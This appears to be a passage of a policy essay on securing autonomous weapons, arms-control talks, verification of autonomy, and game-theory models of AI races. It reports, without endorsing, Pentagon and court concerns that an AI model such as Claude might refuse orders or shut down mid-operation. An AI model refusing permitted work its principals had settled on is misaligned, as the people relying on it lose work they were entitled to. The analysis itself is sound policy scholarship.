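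Current American policy gives security no such head start. The June 2026 White House memorandum lists the reliability and control of AI among its main aims. But Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, point out that the memorandum neither names an office to do this work nor directs money to it. They approve of removing old barriers to adoption but object that the Pentagon has not built the capacity to evaluate what it adopts.

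The principle is harder to apply to weapons than to vaccines. Navigation that resists forged satellite signals protects a drone from hijackers but also makes it deadlier. A rival who watches the United States harden its drones will reasonably see a stronger weapon. The best candidates for early investment are tools that mainly restrain a weapon, such as a dependable shutdown or a limit on where it can operate. Regan and Davidovic suggest that states might even share such methods, but concede that sharing could help an adversary field more effective weapons.

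### Just preparation

Regan and Davidovic also make an ethical case for securing first. The just war tradition in philosophy covers when a state may go to war and how it may fight. A newer branch, which they call *jus ante bellum* or "just preparation", covers how a state may prepare for war in peacetime. They think a state may develop AI-enabled weapons to protect its people, but that it takes on two duties by doing so.

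Autonomous weapons must undergo rigorous testing and legal review before they are fielded. The proposed testing includes verification, which checks that the weapon meets its specification, and validation, which checks that the specification serves the user's purpose. A target recogniser might detect 99 percent of armoured vehicles, as the contract requires, and still fail validation because it cannot tell an ambulance from a troop carrier. Testers would also ask whether a human or a simpler machine would do the job better.

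AI makes the duty more demanding, because these systems often fail outside the conditions their designers planned for, and operators may not be able to understand why they act as they do. Since testers cannot try every situation, Regan and Davidovic would accept some risk of failure, rather than require proof of safety, if engineers make the weapon fail without causing harm. That standard works for accidental failures, such as when a drone loses its bearings and lands. But an enemy who controls the failure will choose a harmful one, so security testers need a stricter standard.

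The other duty is to avoid alarming rivals. In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to protect itself make others feel less safe, and they respond in kind. AI-enabled weapons are especially likely to create one because an observer can't see software, and an aircraft looks the same whether its autopilot is good or bad. A frightened rival may field weapons without testing them, which endangers everyone. Regan and Davidovic therefore want states to avoid talk of an "AI arms race" or of decisive advantage, and to commit publicly to testing before they field anything.

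By this standard, Hegseth's January 2026 memorandum, with its prediction of a race and its slogan that "speed wins", is a mistake even if every American weapon works. But deterrence conflicts with this standard, because a state that wants to deter its enemies must convince them that its weapons are formidable. Regan and Davidovic acknowledge the conflict and recommend a balance without saying where it lies. Public promises are also easy to reverse. Regan and Davidovic cite the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, adopted in 2020, as a reassuring signal, but six years later Hegseth put a section on responsible AI under a heading that included the words "Out with Utopian Idealism".

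### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic tried to hold the Pentagon to a version of this position by contract. American defence and intelligence agencies had used its Claude models since 2024, on terms that ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

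The company's chief executive does not oppose autonomous weapons in principle. In his *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei wrote that even fully autonomous ones "may prove critical for our national defense". But he thought frontier models were not reliable enough to power them, and that the necessary guardrails did not exist. He offered to work with the Pentagon on reliability, but by his account it did not accept. This is almost entirely an argument for waiting, although Amodei worried more about a model's own mistakes than about enemy attacks.

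Hegseth answered that Anthropic wanted a veto over military operations. Emil Michael said the company had expected officials to call it in real time for permission to make an exception. According to The Cipher Brief, he told senators in May that Anthropic's terms blocked uses the Pentagon wanted to develop, including battlefield management and directing interceptions. He also said that Anthropic had questioned the use of its software in the raid that seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

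Michael also made a security argument, warning in a memorandum of 2 March that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. Both sides therefore said they feared a system that fails in battle, Anthropic because it might attack the wrong people and the Pentagon because it might refuse an order.

The quarrel escalated on 27 February, when President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth barred military contractors from doing business with the company. Days later he formally designated it a "supply chain risk" under two laws. Meanwhile the Pentagon was still relying on Claude. Kane and Chaudhry write that the American command in the Middle East used it, through the Maven targeting system, to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran.

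Two courts then ruled differently. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California struck down one designation, blocked the wider bans, and found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism. She also found that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has it.

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. That designation rests on a broader law that does not require a hostile motive, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains. The majority took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not treat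 "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk, as quoted in ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

Both courts could be right on the technical point. Anthropic may have no switch to turn Claude off, and Claude may still refuse a request because of how the company trained it. The majority relied partly on refusals at a government health agency, but the agency was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had since resolved the problem. The Pentagon also tests each new model before approving it, so it has a chance to find refusals in advance.

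For now, the Pentagon can exclude Anthropic from its contracts, while Lin's order against the wider bans stands. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). The court had apparently not decided by early December. Such requests usually fail, but the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer thinks this one has a better chance than most because of the dissent and the conflict with the California ruling (*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026).

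Neither court had to decide whether a frontier model is reliable enough to choose targets. The Pentagon did not wait for an answer before raising the number of companies it allows to supply frontier AI to its most secret networks from one to eight on 1 May. One supplier's refusal therefore does little to slow the military unless other suppliers also refuse.

### If war comes before the weapon is ready

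A military that waits for a secure system may lose before the system arrives. This argument is often decisive for a country already at war, such as Ukraine, because even a drone that the enemy will defeat in three months may be worth having until then.

In peacetime, whether to secure a fleet before fielding it depends on how soon war is likely and how much the delay would reduce the risk of the fleet being disabled. Suppose that war will come within the next ten years and is equally likely to start in any of them. A military can field a fleet now, with a 20 percent chance that the enemy will disable it, or spend a year cutting that chance to 5 percent. If it waits, the chance that it will fight without a working fleet is 14.5 percent, mostly because war could come in the first year, so waiting is better than fielding now. If war will come within five years, that chance rises to 24 percent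 and fielding now is better.

But a military can also field the weapons now and make the same repairs during the first year. In the ten-year example, it would then lack a working fleet only 6.5 percent of the time, which is better than either of the other choices. The case for waiting therefore depends on militaries repairing fielded weapons slowly or not at all, or on early fielding doing harm that this calculation leaves out, such as hijackings, lessons for the enemy and a temptation to strike first.

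Supporters of securing first can also accept fielding a weapon early with limited autonomy. Regan and Davidovic endorse "graded autonomy", in which testers let a weapon do more without supervision as evidence builds up, much as a hospital does with a trainee doctor. A drone might at first only search and report. Later it could finish an attack on a vehicle that its operator picked before jamming cut the link. It would choose targets itself only after further trials. This approach gives soldiers something useful early, but it protects them less well against an enemy who can take over the software, because on some drones the restricted and unrestricted modes differ by a single setting.

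Fielding a system early may also bring less advantage than expected. Kane and Chaudhry argue that operators learn to distrust a model whose weaknesses nobody has mapped, and then work around it, so a rushed system can reach a unit and sit unused. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that leads in AI fade quickly, and reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from nine percent to two in thirteen months. However, Abiri is writing about AI regulation in general, and a small gap between chatbots is weak evidence of who can build more drones. A short lead can also be enough if the war happens during it.

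## The case for limits agreed between rivals, and whether they can be checked

Supporters of arms control think a government acting alone can't solve its problem by fielding weapons early or by holding them back for repairs, because the result depends on what its rival does. If both sides hurry, both end up with poorly tested weapons and neither gains a lead. If only one waits, it may have to fight with too few drones. Both might prefer to slow down together, but neither wants to go first. Ruben Brekelmans, as Dutch defence minister, called this a "prisoner's dilemma", according to Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI*.

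An agreement could let rivals escape the pressure to field autonomous weapons first by making each side's restraint conditional on the other's. But each side must then be able to tell whether the other is complying.

### What a treaty would ban

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of the Geneva Conventions, wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or behave in ways their users cannot predict, and to restrict those that attack only objects. An ICRC lawyer told Le Monde that guns that defend warships against missiles could still be allowed because they work far from civilians, according to Clubic's *La Russie bloque à Genève la voie à un traité*.

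Part of the case for limits is moral. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the ICRC, objects to an algorithm making life-and-death decisions at all. "That's not something that you can fix with better technology," she said in KPBS's *Killer robots* (2026). If she is right, security research cannot make a drone that hunts people acceptable, because using it would be wrong even if no enemy could hack it.

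The legal case depends more on what the technology can do. Soldiers may not attack an enemy who is wounded or surrendering, and the ICRC doubts that software can recognize surrender as a human does, as WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) reports. Better software might weaken this objection, but it would not settle who is responsible for an unlawful killing.

The ICRC also warns in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that users probably will not know who or what an autonomous weapon will strike, or when and where. The warning seems too sweeping for a drone with half an hour of battery and a marked area to search. It is much fairer for a weapon under attack, because the enemy is trying to make it do something its owner did not expect. A ban on unpredictable weapons could therefore become a security requirement if states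 agreed to measure predictability while the weapon was under attack.

Advocates, including Amnesty International, also want rules before armies come to rely on these weapons. Amnesty's argument, made before the November talks, appears in Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, told NPR that criminals and other non-state groups can already buy or build some autonomous weapons. A treaty could bind some of the criminals' suppliers, though not the criminals themselves.

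### Smaller steps

Governments that will not give up a weapon may still agree to make it less alarming. Diplomats call such steps confidence-building measures.

Two rivals could, for example, agree on shared testing standards. Each might declare that every new targeting model goes through a set number of trials under jamming, and that every drone has a working shutdown. Both would keep their weapons, but each would have less reason to think the other is rushing to field them.

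A hotline would help after an accident. If a drone crossed a border and killed a patrol, its owner could call to say that it had malfunctioned or been hijacked, and could offer evidence. The United States and the Soviet Union set a precedent for such contact between enemies in 1972, when they set up regular talks on dangerous encounters between their ships. Notice of exercises would also help prevent misunderstandings, since 500 drones taking off near a disputed strait look much the same whether they are practising or attacking.

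These measures are fairly easy to check, because a state can tell, for example, when its rival doesn't answer a hotline. But they don't make the weapons themselves more secure. A hotline might keep the hijacking of a weapon from leading to war, but it wouldn't fix the flaw that made the hijacking possible.

At UN exchanges on military AI in Geneva in 2026, participants considered options from a binding ban on AI in targeting to voluntary information sharing, but did not reach consensus even on the modest ones, according to the Arms Control Association (2026).

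### Thirteen years of talks

The main forum for negotiating limits is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that bans or restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. Its members took up autonomous weapons in 2013 and held informal meetings of experts from 2014 to 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. A formal group of governmental experts followed. The members decide by consensus, so any member can block a rule. In December 2021 the United States, Russia, India and Israel opposed a ban, and the conference ended without agreement.

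The UN General Assembly votes by majority but cannot make binding law. Its First Committee, which handles disarmament, has passed a resolution on autonomous weapons every year since 2023.

| Committee vote | For | Against | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | A report on states' views |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | Talks in New York open to all states |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | Finished elements of an instrument, "with a view to future negotiations" |
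| 2026 | 163 | 5 | Negotiation of an instrument |

The first count comes from the UN and the last from Clubic. The second and third come from Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) and *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). The full Assembly adopted the 2025 resolution by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025).

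Both resolutions passed by large majorities, but the United States voted for the 2023 one and was one of five countries to vote against the 2026 one, with Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus. The texts had become more demanding, so American policy may have changed less than the votes suggest. Russia opposed both resolutions. China abstained in 2023 and did not vote against the 2026 resolution.

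Outside the UN, governments have preferred voluntary commitments to binding law. In February 2023 the United States issued a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI and autonomy, which more than 50 states have since endorsed, though not China or Russia. Its signatories say they will test military AI rigorously throughout its life and be able to disengage or deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. This comes closer to a security commitment than anything in the UN resolutions, but it is not binding and nobody inspects the results.

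The Netherlands and South Korea began a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in the same month. The United States and China both endorsed the first summit's call to action. At the second, in Seoul in 2024, China declined to endorse the document. At the third, in Spain in February 2026, both countries declined to sign, and only about one in three of the governments present signed. Newswav's article suggests that the two refusals made other countries hesitate, as one would expect in a prisoner's dilemma.

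### What the convention decided in 2026

The CCW's experts finished a three-year assignment on 4 September, when they adopted a report by consensus. The report describes the weapons in question and affirms that complying with the law of war requires human control and judgment. An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), described the weapons as a combination of weapons and other components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention.

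The experts reached consensus by deleting safeguards from the text. American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising it on the last day, according to a Washington Post report relayed by IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*. They removed a requirement that the weapons operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" manner, and another that humans review targets identified by AI before an attack. References to explainability and traceability were also removed. Losing traceability matters particularly for security, because investigators need a record of what a weapon did to tell a hijacking from a malfunction.

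The convention's review conference, which meets every five years, opened on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on binding rules. Russia held up the first day by objecting to the agenda, and the United States then proposed five years of talks on non-binding guidelines.

Delegates compromised on 21 November, agreeing to "elaborate" an instrument within two years without promising to negotiate a treaty, according to AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The experts will also recommend whether it should be binding. "The path to or possibility to have a legally binding instrument is still open," said Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, in News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). But the consensus rule still applies, so one opponent can block a binding instrument in 2028.

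The three main military powers differed in how they resisted, or did not.

- **Russia** told a preparatory meeting in September that existing law is sufficient and that each state should decide how to exercise human control, according to the transcript in the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. In November its delegation insisted on removing any mention of negotiating a binding treaty.
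- **The United States** also opposed a binding commitment. Diplomats told the Guardian, however, that the Americans looked for a consensus text while the Russians obstructed in bad faith, as Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici* reports.
- **China** was among the states that supported a new protocol or were open to one, by the same account. In September it had asked only for a "mutually acceptable mandate".

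China may give up little by supporting a ban. In a 2022 paper for the convention, it described "unacceptable" weapons as ones that, among other things, nobody can stop after launch. Few militaries would want such a weapon, so a ban using that definition would not affect most Chinese programmes.

The treaty's supporters are hard to count. Human Rights Watch (2026) counted 76 states in favour of negotiations in September, 70 of them parties to the convention, and Clubic reports that 95 parties backed a treaty in November. WGCU lists France and Germany as supporters of binding rules, while Antena 3 lists them as opponents. France's September statement probably explains part of the confusion. Its delegate said the next mandate could be for negotiations, then offered to accept something else if others objected.

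The treaty's supporters could leave the convention and negotiate without the countries that are blocking the treaty. Governments did this for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the cluster munitions treaty, thinks 15 months would be enough to negotiate one. Such a treaty might make autonomous weapons less respectable, but it would mostly bind countries that are not racing to field them.

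### Why inspectors cannot see autonomy

Suppose two rivals agree that their drones will attack only after a person has approved the target. An inspector visits an airbase and finds two drones with the same airframe, camera, processor and warhead, but only one waits for approval. The difference is a single value in a settings file, which the inspector cannot detect by weighing, photographing or X-raying the drones.

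*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) gives the example of two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside, though a treaty banned only one of them. Inspectors told them apart by the neutrons from their warheads. A forbidden setting in an autonomous weapon emits no such signal, so inspectors could not detect it this way.

A drone's owner has good reason to refuse an inspector who asks to see its software, because the software would show which vehicles the drone looks for, how confident the model must be before the drone attacks, and how the drone navigates under jamming. A copy of the model would also be as useful to the inspector's side as a captured drone.

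Even if the owner agrees to show the software, the inspector still has to confirm that the drone runs that same software. Engineers can compare digital fingerprints, short codes calculated from a file that change if anyone alters the file. But if the drone's own computer reports the fingerprint, the inspector has to trust a machine that the owner built. A flight test can show that the drone is able to wait for approval, but it cannot rule out another mode in which the drone doesn't wait.

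An update could remove the approval step from the whole fleet on the night the inspector leaves. A country that has destroyed its missiles needs years to replace them, which gives its rival time to notice and respond. But it can switch autonomy back on in minutes, so an inspection may be out of date before the inspector has written the report.

Human control also depends partly on the people using the weapon, so inspecting a drone cannot reveal whether an officer studies each target before approving it.

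Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, is more hopeful, concluding that with enough preparation, verifying AI agreements need be no harder than the problems that nuclear arms control managed. But he mainly discusses AI development that uses thousands of specialised chips. Inspectors can look for a data centre of that size, whereas a drone's target-recognition software runs on one cheap processor. His practical advice applies better to autonomous weapons. He wants governments to develop inspection methods that protect secrets, and to set up an incomplete system early so that they can close its gaps quickly once they have the political will.

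### What they could check instead

If inspectors cannot see whether a weapon is autonomous, negotiators can limit something visible instead. The Conventional Armed Forces in Europe Treaty of 1990 capped tanks, artillery and aircraft, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that its verification measures were similar to those of nuclear agreements. Counting could work for uncrewed fighters and warships, which are large and slow to build. It would work badly for small drones, which workshops can assemble from hobby parts and the Pentagon hopes to buy by the hundred thousand. Negotiators could also cap size, range or warhead weight, which a software update cannot change. These caps would limit firepower, but drones that complied with them could still choose their own targets.

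A limit on target type, such as the ICRC's proposed ban on using autonomous weapons against people, comes closer to addressing what worries most advocates. Inspectors could not confirm compliance in advance, since the target list is also software. They would have to look for violations afterwards in wreckage, video and survivors' injuries, but a video of a drone killing a soldier does not show whether a pilot or a program selected him.

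The weapon's control system could log each approval, with the time, the officer and the picture the officer saw. Every day the military would calculate a fingerprint of the log and give it to a neutral body, which could learn nothing about the contents from the fingerprint alone. If someone later disputed a strike, the military would release the entry for it, and outsiders could check that entry against the fingerprint. A match would prove that nobody had changed the entry since the fingerprint was taken, but not that the entry was true when the system made it or that every drone had kept a log.

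Observed tests would show rivals that a weapon stays inside its permitted area under jamming and shuts down on command. The tests would be more convincing if the observers chose the drone at random from a warehouse. They are good evidence of competent engineering, but they do not show what software the same drones will carry in a war.

A hardware lock would be the strongest safeguard, since an ordinary software update could not remove it. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) discusses devices in AI chips that would refuse to perform disallowed functions. A similar device in a drone could keep the warhead from arming until the device received a person's digitally signed approval. Inspectors already put tamper-evident seals on containers of nuclear material, as *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes, and they could do the same with this device.

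The approval has to reach the drone by radio, which the enemy may be jamming. A lock could allow for this by letting a drone finish attacking a vehicle if its operator approved the attack before the link failed. This would preserve much of autonomy's usefulness under jamming while still preventing the drone from picking a new target. But a wartime government could remove the seals, and small drones are so numerous that its rival might not find out for weeks.

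### Sharing defences with an enemy

Rivals have a common interest in preventing hijackings. Regan and Davidovic feared that sharing safety methods would also help an adversary, but how much it would help depends on what the two sides share.

General security methods are the safest to share with a rival. Civilian engineers already publish ways to sign software updates so that a device rejects forged ones. The security comes from a secret key, and each side keeps its own, so a rival that adopts the method learns nothing about how to break into anyone else's drones. The same is true of a standard procedure for testing a shutdown.

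Test results are harder to share, because a report that a certain drone loses its way under a certain kind of jamming shows an enemy how to jam it. Specific flaws are hard to disclose even when both sides have them. If two armies use the same open-source image model and one finds a way to fool it, telling the other would let both fix the flaw, but it would also give up an attack that might win a battle. Few generals would disclose the flaw during a tense period.

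Methods that mainly restrain a weapon should be easier to share than methods that help it get through the other side's defences, though secure updates do some of both.

The next two years of Geneva talks offer an opening for this. France said in September that the experts still have to work on the technical side of test and evaluation and on legal reviews of modified weapons. The United States also wanted more time to discuss when and how states should review modifications, and proposed voluntary exchanges about how each state applies the law, partly as a confidence-building measure. Both countries are thus willing to discuss software updates, which are the easiest way to break a promise about autonomy.

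### Would only the scrupulous comply?

Many officers and officials reject agreed limits because they think only scrupulous states would obey them. They expect a democracy with a free press and independent courts to keep its promise, and a secretive rival to sign and cheat. There is some historical evidence for this view. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal means of verification, and states have violated it. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows members to demand inspections of a state they suspect of cheating, but no member had done so by 2021.

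Autonomous weapons look especially hard to limit by agreement. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) points out that no outside authority enforces arms control, so states rely on reciprocity. It also says agreements are harder to sustain when many actors can get the technology and when cheating by one gives the others a reason to cheat. Both conditions apply to cheap drones.

Supporters reply that rules can influence even countries that refuse to sign. The United States never ratified the 1997 landmine treaty, yet over time it stopped deploying the mines and reduced its stockpile, as WGCU notes. That example has weakened now that Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have left the treaty because they fear Russia, which never joined. Disapproval seems to restrain countries much less once they expect to be invaded.

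Reciprocal limits don't require trust. A state can promise to hold back only as long as its rival does, and keep the means to respond if the rival cheats. This works when cheating is visible or when the cheating side gains little before the other catches up. A cap on large uncrewed aircraft might therefore work, but a promise to leave autonomy switched off in 100,000 small drones would not, because a state that broke it could gain the advantage on the first morning of a war.

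The objection is weakest against measures that a careful military would adopt anyway. The Pentagon's directive already requires realistic trials and two rounds of senior review for the weapons it covers. An agreement that required the same of Russia and China would demand more of them than of the United States, even if they only partly complied. The United States can offer such an agreement only while it keeps these requirements itself, and the Pentagon is now rewriting the directive.

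## What models of the race predict

The "prisoner's dilemma" that Ruben Brekelmans described is one of several situations two rivals can face. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show which assumptions lead to which situation. Most published models concern a race to build very powerful AI, so some of their assumptions fit autonomous weapons poorly. A small game about weapons makes these models easier to follow and criticise.

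### A game with two states

Suppose two rival states have each developed an attack drone whose software is not yet properly secured. Each decides, without knowing the other's choice, whether to field the drone now or wait until the security work is done. A state gains V if it alone has the drones and loses L if it alone lacks them. If an enemy exploits a flaw in the unsecured drones, their owner loses C. The chance of this is p, so the expected loss from fielding early is pC.

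| This state's result | Rival waits | Rival fields |
|---|---|---|
| **It waits** | 0 | −L |
| **It fields** | V − pC | −pC |

If both field, their advantages cancel and each is left with the risk.

A state should field only if V is greater than pC when it expects its rival to wait, or only if L is greater than pC when it expects its rival to field. The outcome depends on these two comparisons, as three sets of invented numbers illustrate.

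| V | L | pC | Best choice if rival waits | Best choice if rival fields | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 6 | Field (4 beats 0) | Field (−6 beats −10) | Both field and get −6 |
| 10 | 10 | 12 | Wait (0 beats −2) | Wait (−10 beats −12) | Both wait and get 0 |
| 5 | 10 | 6 | Wait (0 beats −1) | Field (−6 beats −10) | Both wait if they trust each other; otherwise both field |

With V and L at 10 and pC at 6, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma. Both would prefer the 0 they get if both wait to the −6 they get if both field, but fielding is better for each of them whatever the other does. A promise to wait would not hold without a penalty for breaking it. If pC rises to 12, each state waits out of self-interest and they don't need a treaty.

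When V is only 5, each state prefers to wait if its rival waits and to field if its rival fields. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but will chase rabbits if they doubt their partners. If a state thinks its rival will wait with probability q, waiting has an average payoff of −10(1 − q) and fielding has one of 5q − 6. Waiting is better only if q is above 0.8, so a state that is 75 percent sure of its rival's restraint will still field. Hotlines and declared testing standards could help by raising q, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma reassurance alone would not change either state's choice.

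In a fourth case, where V is 10, L is 5 and pC is 7, each state wants to field the weapons only if the other doesn't, so one probably fields them and the other accepts being behind.

People who want to field first tend to believe that L is large and pC is small, while those who want to secure first think pC is larger than officials admit. They therefore disagree partly about which row of the table describes the world, and evidence on the size of V could settle some of that disagreement.

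### How better security can leave both sides worse off

Suppose V and L stay at 10 and C is 20. If p is 0.6, then pC is 12, so both states wait and get 0. If researchers halve p to 0.3, pC falls to 6 and both states field their drones. Each then ends up at −6, worse off than before even though the drones are much safer.

Both states switch to fielding the weapons when p falls below 0.5, and just under that point each gets nearly −10. Further research gradually reduces the loss, to −2 each at p = 0.1, but they return to 0 only if security is perfect.

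This result assumes, among other things, that the drones are worth nothing once both sides have them. If they also save soldiers' lives, and each army values that at 1 whatever its rival does, both states are better off fielding than waiting once p falls below 0.05. Even with this benefit, modest progress in security does harm, and only very good security helps.

The perverse effect also requires that the states were waiting because of the risk. If they are going to field anyway, or if officials ignore p, cutting p from 0.3 to 0.1 improves their result from −6 to −2. Given Hegseth's insistence on speed, a somewhat better security report would probably change few fielding decisions in Washington. Better security therefore looks like a plain gain for small drones, which several armies are already rushing to buy. The perverse effect is more plausible for weapons that militaries still hold back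 because they don't trust them.

The effect of security research also depends on what it achieves. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, modelled two competitors who can speed up or pause at any time while safety improves at a steady rate. They had AI companies in mind but think the results might also apply to the United States and China. In the model, a disaster can happen only while the leader's technology is ahead of what safety research can handle. A lower risk of disaster favours racing, as in the drone game, but faster progress in safety favours restraint, because a competitor that pauses does not have to pause for long. Security research may therefore encourage haste if it makes a hastily built weapon a little less dangerous, but discourage it if it shortens the wait for a secure one. Racing remained a possible outcome in their model even when safety progressed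 very fast.

### Why more information can raise the danger

A state can also field a weapon after doing half the security work. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this kind of partial shortcut for teams competing to build the first powerful AI.

Each of n teams has a random capability c between 0 and µ. Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

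A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The number µ measures how much skill matters compared with shortcuts. When µ is high, the gaps between teams are usually too wide for anyone to close by skipping precautions. µ is probably high for a large uncrewed fighter that takes many years to develop. It is lower for a cheap drone bought in six-month rounds, since a month of extra security testing could decide which drone arrives first.

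Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Each then has a 1/n chance of winning. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, so the expected gain is εse/µ. The cost is the extra chance of disaster if it would have won anyway, which is ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which gives

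s = µ/(en), or s = 1 if µ is at least en.

The chance of disaster is 1 − s, where s is the level of precaution. With µ = 2, two teams that are bitter enemies (e = 1) take full precautions (s = 1), so the chance of disaster is zero. Five such teams choose s = 0.4, which raises the chance to 60 percent.

If each team knows its own capability x but not the others', it chooses a safety level of s = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so weaker teams take more risk. If every team knows every other team's capability, the most capable team wins with a safety level of s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up. With a lead of 0.2 and e = 1, its safety level is only 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 percent, because the runner-up has nothing to lose by dropping all precautions.

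Averaging over all the possible capabilities gives the overall danger. For two bitter enemies, the formulas produce these figures:

| µ | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

A leader who can see a rival just behind knows that a shortcut could change the result. A team that knows neither its own capability nor its rival's cannot tell whether it would, and in most races it wouldn't. Less hostility also lowers the danger. At µ = 2, when everyone knows both capabilities, reducing e from 1 to 0.5 lowers it from 42 percent to 23 percent. Full information is usually more dangerous than private information, though it can be safer when both e and µ are low, and the danger is always lowest when teams have no information at all.

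Fudenberg and Koh reach nearly the opposite conclusion to *Racing to the Precipice*, which seems to argue against transparency between rivals. In their model, restraint becomes harder when competitors can temporarily hide new capabilities, because a cheat can build a bigger lead before anyone responds. The results differ because teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose once and can't react to each other, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's competitors keep watching and adjusting. Militaries that update their drones every few months are more like Fudenberg and Koh's competitors.

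The two models are compatible if one concerns evidence that a rival is keeping a promise, which supports restraint, and the other concerns evidence that the rival has nearly caught up, which encourages shortcuts. The Beijing parade of September 2025, which prompted Washington to hurry its own uncrewed fighters, mostly provided evidence that China had nearly caught up.

### Leaders, laggards and hostility

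In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) asked when a state fields a new technology before learning how to reduce its risks. In their model, two states compete over many rounds. Each has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3 and some chance of moving up a level in every round.

In each round, a state can wait or field any version that its knowledge allows. A more capable version is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. A state with level-2 knowledge can field its best version with a higher risk of disaster or a level-1 version with a lower one. At level 3, the state has mastered the technology and the risk disappears. The winner gets 0 and the loser gets −e, where e is again the degree of hostility. If a disaster occurs, both states get −1, which is always worse than losing.

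When hostility is low enough, both states wait until one of them has mastered the technology. Stafford and colleagues derive a condition for this that holds in part of the range of cases they studied. Hostility times the chance that the level-1 version settles the contest must be at most twice the risk of the cautious option. If that chance is 10 percent and the risk is 1 percent, both states wait as long as hostility (e) is 0.2 or less.

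Above that point, the result depends on the laggard. If hostility is moderate, or the laggard's technology is too poor to give it much chance of success, the laggard does not field autonomous weapons unless it catches up. The leader also waits or fields the cautious version. In these cases, danger rises if the laggard catches up, because both states then start fielding weapons.

If hostility is high and the laggard's technology is good enough to win, the laggard fields the best version it has, despite the risk, because it will probably lose if it waits. The leader may then field early too, to end the contest before the laggard causes a disaster. Here the danger falls if the laggard catches up, because it can then achieve the same performance more safely. *Safety Not Guaranteed* thus contradicts the common belief that a close race is always the most dangerous.

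There is some evidence that people behave as the models predict. In a laboratory AI race, participants who were behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option, and participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices, according to *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026). Defence ministries may not behave like participants in an experiment, but the finding matters because the models assume that competitors calculate their best move, which real people might not do.

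It is hard to say which country is the laggard in autonomous weapons, because American officials think they lead in AI models but trail in drones. Chinese planners may worry about their own weak areas. If each side focuses on the areas where it trails, both could act like capable laggards at once, which the model does not allow for.

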